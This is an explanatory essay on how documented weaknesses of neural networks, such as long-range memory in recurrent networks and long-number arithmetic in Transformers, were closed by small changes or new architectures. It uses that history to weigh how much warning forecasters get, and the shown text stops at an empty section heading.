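# Small changes or new architectures: how weaknesses in neural networks have been overcome, and how much warning to expect

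## What counts as a gap, a small change and a new architecture

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from a large set of adjustable numbers, not from rules that a programmer wrote. These networks have dominated AI since the 2010s, and over about the same period researchers have published accounts of tasks the networks cannot do, such as adding long numbers, handling inputs longer than those in training, recombining familiar parts, and making use of a very long document. A capability gap is a documented task that neural networks fail at but people or simple programs can do. Many of these gaps have since closed. How they closed matters to people who forecast AI progress, because they often cite current gaps as evidence of how far off future abilities are.

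Suppose the best current models fail at planning. Their failure is evidence that good machine planning is ten years away, not one, only if models would be less likely to fail when it is one year away. If most past gaps closed through small changes, systems looked about as deficient just before a jump as they did long before it, so a known weakness is weak evidence about when the gap will close. It is much stronger evidence if gaps usually stayed open until someone invented a new kind of network.

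A 2024 essay, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, splits the problem into three questions: whether the weakness is real, whether larger models will remove it, and, if they won't, whether tools and surrounding software can get past it. By the essay's reasoning, getting from present systems to dangerous ones requires a major breakthrough only if the weakness is real and neither larger models nor tools can overcome it. The author was unsure, and gave a 65% chance that the existing design, with tools, would improve until it could do original AI research. Some of the main evidence that the weakness was real came from a set of block-stacking problems on which every large language model did badly. A few months later the author added a note at the top saying that OpenAI's new model o1-preview did much better on them and that readers should update "significantly".

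### How a Transformer produces text

Most well-documented gaps concern the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all large language models still use. *Introduction to Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2026) explains how it works using the sentence "The cat sat on the mat."

A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has an ID number, and the network replaces each ID with a learned list of numbers, a vector. Both occurrences of "the" in Jiang's example share one ID and so get the same vector. The network therefore needs a signal that marks each token's position, called the position encoding. In the original Transformer, this is a second vector $p_i$ added to the token's vector $e_{id}$, giving $x_i = e_{id} + p_i$. The resulting vector for "cat" in second place then differs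 from the one for "cat" anywhere else.

The central operation is attention, which mixes information between tokens. From each token's vector the network computes three more, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, by multiplying with learned tables of numbers. To update the token at position $t$, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including $t$, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

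$$z_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. Jiang gives a toy example for "the cat sat" that leaves out this division. The scores for the three words are 1, 0 and 1, which give weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. With values of [2, 0], [0, 2] and [1, 1], the new vector for "sat" is about [1.26, 0.74]. The sum doesn't depend on word order, so swapping "the" and "cat" gives the same result. This is why the position encoding matters so much in several of the best-known failures.

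After attention, a small network transforms each token's vector separately. These two steps make a block, and a large model stacks dozens of blocks. After the last block, the network turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Jiang's illustration, the probabilities after "The cat sat on the" are 0.41 for "mat", 0.19 for "floor" and 0.11 for "sofa". One run through all the blocks is a forward pass. To write, the model repeatedly picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass. Every pass has the same number of sequential steps, however hard the question, so a model can get more steps only by writing more tokens. When it writes out intermediate steps before its answer, researchers call them a chain of thought. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model accepts at once.

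The adjustable numbers in all these tables are the parameters, or weights, and training sets their values. The parameters start out random. The network assigns a probability to the next token in a piece of real text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter to make the true token more probable (formally, to reduce $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of that token). Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. This is called pre-training, and the shorter phases that follow it, such as training on instructions, are called post-training.

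### Ways of closing a gap

Given that machinery, a gap can close in five ways.

- *Scale alone* means more computing power, parameters or data and no change of method. GPT-3, which was in essence a much larger GPT-2, could translate between languages although its training text was mostly English.
- A *workaround* gets the task done without repairing the network. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, gives the example of models that write and run a short Python program where they used to attempt the sum in text.
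- A *component change* alters one part of the network or its data format and leaves the rest as it was. Meta's Llama 3 had a context window of 8,192 tokens and Llama 3.1 one of 128,000, mostly, according to Skarupke, because engineers better understood how to stretch the position encoding.
- A *new training stage* adds a further phase of training to an existing kind of network. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by setting hard problems to its earlier model V3 and reinforcing whatever led to right answers.
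- A *new architecture* is a different basic design, which developers must train from the start. The Transformer was one when it displaced recurrent networks, which work through a text one token after another.

The last boundary is the hardest to draw. Skarupke observes that the code of a modern open model still looks like the 2017 design, a stack of attention blocks, matrix multiplications and normalization layers, though almost every detail has changed. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of open models last updated in April 2026, also finds GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 surprisingly similar in structure. Yet DeepSeek V3 uses mixture of experts, which replaces the small network inside most blocks with 257 networks. One is always on, and a router selects eight of the other 256 for each token, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active at a time. This is a big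 change, but still a component change, because attention and the overall stack remain.

Other writers draw the line in different places. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) separate "evolutions" of current methods from "paradigm shifts" such as completely novel architectures, which they consider nearly impossible to forecast. They discuss Mamba among the evolutions, but it is a new architecture by the definition above, because it keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. By contrast, the 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists training on human feedback (2022) and chain of thought (2024) alongside the Transformer as landmark discoveries, though neither changed the network's design. A claim that some ability "needed a new paradigm" can therefore mean anything from a new training stage to a new network design.

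### How large is a change?

"Small" is ambiguous too. It can refer to how much of the design a change alters, how much retraining it needs, or how much it improves performance. A change can be small in one sense and large in another.

DeepSeek's R1 has the same architecture as V3, so there was no change on the first measure. But the effect on mathematics and coding was large enough that, as Skarupke describes it, the other laboratories quickly followed once OpenAI's o1 had proved that the approach worked. Grouped-query attention is nearly the reverse. It makes several attention units share one set of keys and values, which changes every block of the network, but the model performs almost the same on tests. Its benefit is that it saves memory. Calling Python does not change the architecture. The user no longer sees basic arithmetic errors, but the network itself is no better at adding.

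The usual assumption that retraining takes little computing power compared with pre-training is out of date. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later training stages have started to match and even overtake pre-training as the largest consumer of computing power. A laboratory can now use most of its training compute to close a gap without changing the architecture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is closer to the older view. It says pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, while post-training is only "moderately compute-intensive", though it needs a lot of human labor.

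The third measure depends on the metric used. Llama's context window, the amount of text the model accepts, grew about sixteenfold, but its usable context, the part it can use reliably, may be much shorter. To compare many kinds of change, researchers sometimes use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation the old method would need to match the new one. Small effects also add up. Skarupke doubts that removing any one of the recent refinements would make models much worse, but thinks that enough of them together can produce a step change, and gives longer context as the example.

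### Dates to track

The statement that a gap "took five years to close" has no clear meaning until someone fixes the endpoints. Four dates are useful:

1. Researchers document the weakness.
2. Someone shows a fix in a small model.
3. A fix or a workaround reaches deployed systems, the ones people actually use.
4. The weakness is gone on a demanding test.

Notice is the time an observer has to prepare. It runs from the first public sign that a gap can be closed to its closing in deployed systems, which usually means from the second date to the third. Those two dates can also come in the opposite order, because a workaround such as a calculator can reach products before anyone has repaired even a small network.

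A gap that has closed in a small test model may also stay open in products for years. The test model may have been trained only on the one task, and a company that serves many kinds of users will not retrain a general model for a fix that makes it worse at other tasks. Skarupke mentioned in January 2026 that alternatives to standard attention, including Mamba's successor Mamba 2, had been improving steadily in the literature, but that the big models were not really using them yet. Someone reading only the papers would have dated the change too early, but would have had a warning that the products might not have given.

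The fourth date is the hardest to pin down, because it depends on the test. ARC-AGI is a family of visual puzzles that most people find easy. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised it, published the first version in 2019, and no model reached the target score of 85% until December 2024. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a July survey of open weaknesses, contrasts this with the third version, on which OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 10%. The gap had closed on the first version but not on the third. One reader of the survey called the change between versions relatively small and took the low score as a sign that the models' abilities are patchy. A reply pointed out that the first version consists of still images and the third of simple video games, so the skills needed for the first are more like a prerequisite for the third. Both readings are possible, since a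 harder test may reveal that an old weakness remains or may just introduce a new task. A high score on an old public test, on the other hand, may overstate what has changed, because test questions tend to leak into training data, as Live Science reported in an article on reasoning failures.

The same July survey shows how far apart the third and fourth dates can be. Products with million-token windows were already on sale, but models recalled even a single fact less accurately at such lengths, and combining several facts from across the text was still partly unsolved.

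### Details or design

People tend to take one of two simple positions on the same list of weaknesses. The first is that the weaknesses are details that engineering will remove. Skarupke once expected that language models would need algorithmic breakthroughs to get over their odd mistakes, but now thinks developers can "hill-climb our way out of this", one modest improvement at a time. This position is supported by past predictions that turned out wrong. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) lists limits that people had thought fundamental: that a language model could never learn from a handful of examples, outdo its training data, or reason beyond a fixed number of steps. Each claim was already partly wrong by March 2025. Carlini suggested that the last barrier might be producing new knowledge. Genewein and colleagues now cite an AI-built proof about the forced Navier–Stokes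 equations, which describe fluid flow, so that barrier has gone too.

The opposing view is that the weaknesses come from a wrong design. Chollet argued in 2024 that language models of any size match patterns from a vast store of examples and cannot reason about anything really new. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think language models themselves are the mistake, though LeCun would stay within deep learning and Marcus would combine it with something else. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, the company's researcher Francesca Rossi argues more mildly that larger networks alone will not fix failures of logic and consistency. Carlini illustrates the opposing view with an analogy in which a taller tower gets you closer to the Moon, and a hot-air balloon closer still, but you need a rocket to arrive. We know from physics why the balloon fails, but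 Carlini knows of no comparable law for language models. Carlini still expects something fundamental to get in the way eventually, but admits to having no idea what.

Neither position is enough for a forecast. Those who trust in engineering argue mainly from gaps that have closed, which is a biased sample. Those who blame the design may be right that a new one is needed but wrong about how long it will take. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes the second point with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted $T$ years has a $T/(T+t)$ chance of lasting at least $t$ more. The Transformer has been the leading design for nine years, so the rule gives an even chance of a successor within nine years and, since $9/12$ is 75%, a one-in-four chance within three. These estimates are weak because the rule ignores what researchers are working on and the history behind it has only a few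 entries. But they do show that "needs a new architecture" and "is decades away" are separate claims, and that the second needs its own argument.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that models have this weakness but no longer expects it to delay superintelligence for long. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he notes that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful at work because of it. Eleven days earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he had shortened his forecast for superintelligence from "at least the better part of a decade" to 2030 at the latest, because he expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers soon.

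## Long-range memory: recurrent networks give way to the Transformer

Long-range memory is the clearest case of a weakness that required a new architecture to overcome. Before the Transformer, the standard networks for text were recurrent, and they made poor use of words that had appeared much earlier. A student in Munich worked out why in 1991. Researchers then solved parts of the problem with smaller changes, before leading language models moved to the Transformer in 2018.

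### Why the training signal fades

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far, a vector known as the hidden state. At step $t$ it combines the new token $x_t$ with the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The function $f$ has the same weights at every step, and $h$ stays the same size however long the text is. To continue "The keys that I left on the kitchen table this morning" with "are" rather than "is", the network must retain the information that "keys" is plural through the nine words that follow it.

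To learn this, the network needs a training signal that reaches back to "keys". The training algorithm computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the error. To find how the hidden state at an early step affected the state $q$ steps later, it multiplies together the effects of all the steps in between:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-q}} = \prod_{m=t-q+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_m}{\partial h_{m-1}}$$

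In a network with a single unit, each factor is a number. If every factor is 0.9, then after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of its original size (the vanishing gradient). If every factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable (the exploding gradient). Real networks have many units, so the factors are matrices, but the same thing happens.

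Sepp Hochreiter did this analysis in a 1991 diploma thesis and later summarized it in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. Two obvious remedies, larger weights and a higher learning rate, don't work. Each factor is a weight times the slope of the unit's response curve, and for the usual S-shaped curve of the time that slope was at most 0.25, so a weight smaller than 4 gives a factor below 1. Larger weights push the unit onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each training step) strengthens the signals from recent and distant words by the same proportion, so the recent ones still dominate.

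Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that recurrent networks can store information over long sequences, but that the standard training method struggles to find the weights for it. They trained a single recurrent unit to store one bit from the first three steps of a sequence and hold it while random noise came in. A solution existed, because with a weight above 1 the unit has two stable states, and small noise can't move it from one to the other. But as the sequences got longer, training almost never found it. They then proved that no choice of weights avoids the problem for memories of this kind, because the stability that protects a stored bit against noise also makes the gradient shrink exponentially.

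### The LSTM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, got around the repeated multiplication. Their network, the LSTM, has memory cells whose contents change by addition:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new information, and the input gate $i_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it enters the cell. Along this path every factor in the product is exactly 1, so the product over 100 steps is still $1^{100} = 1$. An output gate controls when the cell's contents reach the rest of the network. Without gates, a single weight would have to let in the relevant word and keep out the irrelevant ones after it, so training would pull that weight in opposite directions.

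The LSTM did much better on artificial tests. In one of them, the last symbol of a sequence repeated the first, so the network had to remember the first symbol until the end. With a gap of four steps, an older training method succeeded in up to 78% of trials. With ten steps it never succeeded, even after five million training sequences. The LSTM succeeded with a gap of 100 steps in every trial after about 5,000 sequences. It also handled a gap of 1,000 steps in a harder version with random symbols in between.

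By the definitions given earlier, the LSTM is closer to a component change, although the 1997 paper presents it as a new architecture. The network still reads one token after another, and only its units are different. Later work suggests that an even smaller change might have been enough for some purposes. In *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mikolov, Joulin and colleagues (2014) forced some units of a plain recurrent network to change slowly. The modified network did about as well as an LSTM on standard language-modeling tests. The exploding gradient also has a simple remedy, which is to scale the gradient down whenever it exceeds a threshold. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proposed this in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, 21 years after the original diagnosis.

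On ordinary text, however, the LSTM's memory was much shorter than 1,000 steps. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that a standard LSTM language model made effective use of about 200 tokens of context, and was much less sensitive to word order in the distant part of that context than in the nearby part. This limit held regardless of model size, so scale alone was not going to extend the model's memory.

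### Attention

By 2014 researchers were translating text with pairs of recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, converted the source sentence into a vector, and the second, the decoder, generated the translation from it. The vector had a fixed size, so a 60-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a six-word one.

Four papers from September 2014 concern this weakness. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) found that neural translators did badly on long sentences. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reported that the trouble began at around 20 words and, as a workaround, proposed cutting the sentence into clauses and translating them separately.

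In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) made a very small change by feeding in the source sentence backwards. This put its first words next to the first words of the translation, which gave training some short connections to start from, although the average distance between matching words stayed the same. The score on English-to-French translation rose from 25.9 to 30.6 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations. To their surprise, long sentences stopped being a problem for their LSTM.

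The fourth paper, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), removed the bottleneck by keeping one vector for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder scores all these vectors against its current state and averages them with weights based on the scores. This is nearly the Transformer's form of attention, except that a small network computes the scores. Sutskever and colleagues credit Alex Graves with an earlier attention mechanism.

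Bahdanau and colleagues compared translators with and without attention, trained on the same data. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75, and quality did not fall on sentences of 50 words or more. A translator with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the 50-word version without attention. One test sentence said that a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The translator without attention translated the first half correctly but then strayed from the meaning, ending with the patient's state of health.

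Someone ranking the approaches by score in late 2014 would have put the reversal trick ahead of attention, which nearly all language models now depend on. Sutskever and colleagues list their single reversed LSTM at 30.59 on the same test set and the best attention model at 28.45. The comparison is unfair, because their network was deeper and had a vocabulary of 80,000 French words against the attention model's 30,000.

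Attention was still a component change at this point, since both the encoder and the decoder remained recurrent. It was also enough to solve the original problem with long sentences. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a deeper recurrent translator with attention that showed no loss of quality on sentences of over 70 words. The long-sentence gap in translation therefore closed about two years after researchers had documented it and a year before the Transformer.

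### The Transformer drops recurrence

What remained was a problem of speed. A recurrent network can't compute $h_{100}$ until it has $h_{99}$, so adding more processors does little to speed up training on a long text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and let attention do all the work of moving information between words. Their comparison of the two kinds of layer, for a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, comes down to three quantities (ignoring constant factors):

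| | Recurrent layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | $n \cdot d^2$ | $n^2 \cdot d$ |
| Steps that must run one after another | $n$ | 1 |
| Longest path between two tokens | $n$ | 1 |

The last row matters for the vanishing gradient because the signal from the hundredth word to the first passes through 99 multiplications in a recurrent layer, while attention connects the two words directly.

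On English-to-German translation, the large Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, had scored 26.36 with more than three times as much training computation. On English-to-French, the large Transformer scored 41.8 after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, while the best earlier combination had scored 41.29 with about 50 times the computation. A smaller Transformer, trained for 12 hours, beat every earlier system on German but scored only 38.1 on French, below several older single networks.

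None of these results directly measures long-range memory. In the peer reviews published by the conference, NIPS (2017), one reviewer noticed this and asked for an evaluation specifically on long sentences. The evidence in 2017 showed that the Transformer trained faster and translated better, but the case for its memory rested mainly on the path-length argument.

### Was it a paradigm shift?

The Transformer was a new architecture, but most of its parts already existed. Attention was three years old. Vaswani and colleagues also cite earlier work for self-attention (attention within a single text), layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) and residual connections. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, much as the LSTM adds to its memory cell, and they help the training signal pass through many layers for the same reason. ByteNet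 and other recent translation models had already dropped recurrence, as the Transformer did, and replaced it with convolutions, which combine neighboring words in parallel. The Transformer's main additions were a scaling factor in the attention formula and several attention units used side by side.

The reviewers disagreed about how new the architecture was. One called it "entirely novel". Another found none of the techniques "strikingly novel in themselves" but considered the combination, with the details needed to make it work, a major achievement. This reviewer had spent a lot of time reimplementing the model, and reported that many settings appeared only in the code and that a simple training method that worked for LSTMs seemed to fail here. The second reviewer's description seems the better one, because anyone following translation research in 2016 could have listed most of the ingredients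 and seen that several groups were trying to get rid of sequential processing. "Paradigm shift" fits the consequences, but it suggests an idea without precursors. Still, observers in 2016 could not have known which attempt would work best, or by how much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM at about 77 for the training budgets of 2017.

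Specialists noticed the paper immediately. Before the conference had taken place, the reviewer who reimplemented the model wrote that it was "already the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to replicate the results. Language models based on the Transformer followed within about a year. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) described OpenAI's first GPT model, a 12-layer Transformer with a context window of 512 tokens, which set new records on 9 of 12 language tasks. The researchers chose the Transformer because they thought LSTMs had restricted earlier models to a short range. Their results don't show how much the longer range helped, because they also trained on whole books, while a rival LSTM model had used text with its sentences shuffled. In October 2018, 16 months after the Transformer paper, *BERT*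 (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported the best results yet on eleven tasks with another Transformer.

The gap took 27 years to close, measured from the diagnosis to Transformer language models. But leading language models built on the Transformer appeared only 12 to 16 months after the first public Transformer, and that interval is closer to the warning an observer would have had.

### What the Transformer gave up

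The drawback of attention is that its computation grows with the square of the text's length, shown as $n^2$ in the table. Vaswani and colleagues mostly used vectors of length 512. At that size, an attention layer needs about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent one for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about ten times as much for a text of 5,000 tokens. This made attention efficient for translating sentences but inefficient for reading books, and the 2017 paper already suggested limiting attention to nearby words when texts are very long.

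A recurrent network keeps only its hidden state, so it needs no more memory after a million tokens than after ten. A Transformer, as *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains, keeps a store of past information that grows with the text, and the computation needed to consult it grows too. A recurrent network also revises its hidden state at every token, so it can in principle track a situation, such as the position in a long chess game, through any number of changes. A Transformer has no such state to update and must work out the current position in a fixed number of layers.

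Early Transformer language models also worked within a fixed window and could not use any text before it. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how far back different models could make use of the text. Their own model reached 80% further than recurrent networks and 450% further than the ordinary Transformer, so the ordinary Transformer reached only about a third as far as the recurrent networks it was replacing. Google AI (2019) attributed this short reach to the fixed window, but said the ordinary Transformer was still generally the better language model. Transformer-XL got past the window by bringing back a form of recurrence. It processes text in segments and stores the vectors from the previous segment so that the next segment can attend to them.

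## Arithmetic: adding and multiplying long numbers

Attention gives a Transformer direct access to every token in its window, but the network still has to learn which tokens to combine. Learning this is most of the difficulty in long addition. A child who can add single digits and carry a one can add numbers of any length, and a short program can do it without mistakes, but for years language models could add only short numbers.

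*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of the problem, cites reports of it going back to tests by Saxton and colleagues in 2019 and Nogueira and colleagues in 2021. OpenAI released GPT-3 between the two, in 2020. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 did poorly on arithmetic until they gave it some extra training examples.

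One cause is that long numbers are rare in training text. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* that integers of 15 or more digits almost never appear in print. But Transformers trained only on sums also had trouble, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The weakness doesn't affect every kind of neural network. Lee and colleagues mention that the Neural GPU, a different design from 2015, could add binary numbers longer than any in its training.

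### Carries run against the order of writing

To add 128 + 367 on paper, you start at the right. 8 + 7 is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is 9, and 1 + 3 is 4, which gives 495. A language model has to write the 4 first. To get it right, the model must work out whether the tens column carries, which can depend on every column further right. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but if either number goes up by one, the answer is 1000 and every digit is different.

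Lee and colleagues proved that a procedure that writes the highest digit of a sum first needs all the digits of both numbers from the start, while one that writes the lowest digit first needs only two digits and a carry at each step. They therefore trained a small Transformer, with 10.6 million parameters, to add numbers of up to three digits and write the answer backwards, so that 128 + 367 = 495 became 128 + 367 = 594. With answers in the ordinary order, accuracy leveled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With reversed answers, the network went from being unable to add to adding perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Only the data format changed, much as when Sutskever and colleagues reversed sentences for translation in 2014.

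Training on sums with every step written out needed even fewer examples, about 1,000, though each example was much longer. Whichever format was used, the network did not learn to add numbers longer than those it had trained on. Lee and colleagues found that reversed answers can make a model less accurate if it has already learned from numbers in the normal order, as every general language model has.

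The usual explanation, that reversal lets the network learn the schoolbook routine, may also be too simple. *Shattered Compositionality* (January 2026) reports that small Transformers trained to add four numbers at once learned the highest digits first, even when they had to write the lowest digits first.

### Losing track of the columns

To get the tens digit of 128+367, the model must combine the 2 and the 6, which are the second and sixth characters of the text. The original Transformer's position encoding counts from the beginning of the text. Jelassi and colleagues explain that such a network has to learn the rules of addition separately for each digit place. A network trained only on five-digit numbers has therefore learned nothing about a sixth digit.

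They compared this with relative positions, which encode the distance between two tokens, so that the same rule can apply anywhere in a number. Their networks produced all the digits of the answer at once rather than one by one, and trained on numbers of up to five digits. With absolute positions, the best network got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. With relative positions, one network scored 99.9% on ten-digit sums and 97.2% on 15-digit sums, but only 21.3% on 20-digit sums. A larger version of that network did worse on 15-digit sums, scoring 47.3%, but in a related design that reuses the same layer, the larger version did much better.

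Abacus embeddings, a more direct solution, number the digits within each number instead of within the text. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, write all the numbers backwards, so that the units digit always comes first. The example sum then looks like this:

| Text | 8 | 2 | 1 | + | 7 | 6 | 3 | = | 5 | 9 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
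| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All the tens digits now carry the same label, 2, so the network can match them directly. But the label 57 would never appear in training on 20-digit numbers, so McLeish and colleagues started the count at a random number between 1 and 100 during training. Short sums then used labels up to about 120, which trained the network on the labels it would need for 100-digit numbers.

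Each addition run used 20 million training sums and one Nvidia RTX A4000 graphics card for 24 hours. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, a standard Transformer with Abacus embeddings, the new position signal, scored 92.9% on longer sums of up to 100 digits. The score rose to 99.1% when the researchers also fed the input back in at later layers and reused some of the layers. Most of the headline 99% result therefore came from the position signal, but reaching it also required the other changes.

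A second group independently had the same idea and called it position coupling. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) later extended it in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* by having the network write out running totals. After training on sums of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, their model could add 30 numbers of 30 digits each with at least 90% accuracy.

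### How tokenizers cut up numbers

All these experiments gave each digit its own token, but commercial models often don't. The vocabulary of GPT-3's tokenizer consisted of strings that were common in text, so 710 might be one token and 711 two. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe how developers moved away from this. Google's PaLM, Meta's first two Llama models and Mistral split numbers into single digits, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split them into groups of three, starting from the left.

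Starting from the left causes trouble because the groups don't line up. Singh and Strouse forced the GPT models to group from the right by adding commas:

| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| With commas | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the two matching groups: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Without them, 830 + 352 makes 1182, which is one digit too long for the first group of the answer, so its last digit, plus a carry, goes into the second group.

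On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Without commas, when the answer was longer than both numbers, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time, and it almost always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Separators such as # worked about as well as commas, so the improvement didn't come from familiarity with commas. Extra tokens that left the groups misaligned didn't help, so it didn't come from additional computation either.

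Users can work around the problem by typing commas in long numbers, while developers can change a component, the tokenizer. Companies did adopt this kind of arithmetic repair, though not all in the same form.

### Multiplication

In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (*Faith and Fate*, 2023) then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on numbers of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. Training it long after its score had stopped improving cost $50,000 and made no difference.

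They concluded that Transformers match fragments of problems they have seen before instead of learning a procedure. One piece of evidence is that correct answers were more common when the training data contained the same partial calculations. Another is that when Transformers multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of correct final answers came with at least one error in the written steps.

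Their theoretical argument is about accumulating mistakes. If a task has $n$ steps and each goes wrong independently with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of getting through without a mistake is

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially as the task grows. From this they argued that Transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks. The formula is sound under its assumptions, but it doesn't say how small $\epsilon$ can become, and it leaves out a model that goes back and corrects its work.

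Multiplication is harder than addition because the columns mix. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write it as follows. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero. Column $k$ of the product collects the sum $s_k$, and adding the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the previous column gives a running sum $\hat{c}_k$:

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}$$

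The last digit of $\hat{c}_k$ is the answer's digit in column $k$, and any remaining digits form the carry to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 is 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. With two four-digit numbers, the middle column needs four products plus a carry that depends on all the columns before it.

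Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer on products of this size, with the digits already reversed. After standard training it got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. It learned the first few digits and the last one, but never the middle ones. A 12-layer network did no better, though the researchers cite an earlier result of 95% from a model with two billion parameters.

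The same two-layer network scored 100% when trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. Training begins with examples that include all the written steps. At each later stage, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the beginning of those steps, until only the question and answer are left and the network has to do the missing work internally. Bai and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer computes products of pairs of digits and stores them at earlier tokens, and its second layer collects the products used in each column.

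This suggested a more direct fix. The researchers gave the network a small extra output during training, which had to predict the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ at each digit. With this added signal, the network reached 99% accuracy without writing out any steps.

The experiment is good evidence that the fault lay in the training. The network could represent multiplication, but ordinary next-token training got stuck before finding a solution. In a summary, the UChicago Data Science Institute instead says the standard model lacks an architecture for storing and retrieving intermediate results, but this is hard to reconcile with the success of an identical network. However, the fix requires knowing the right intermediate quantity in advance, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs applies only to this task.

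*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the digits are arranged. If the digit products are placed in a two-dimensional grid, every step involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to do the multiplication. By this account, the distant connections that Bai and colleagues had to teach are needed only because Transformers read numbers as a single line.

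In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, relative positions did not help with multiplication, but adding 50 long examples to 5,000 short ones let a network go from five-digit to 35-digit numbers when multiplying by a three-digit number. Cho and colleagues extended both factors, from ten digits each to 20 digits and 15 digits, with a typical accuracy of at least 78%.

### The leading models of 2025 and 2026

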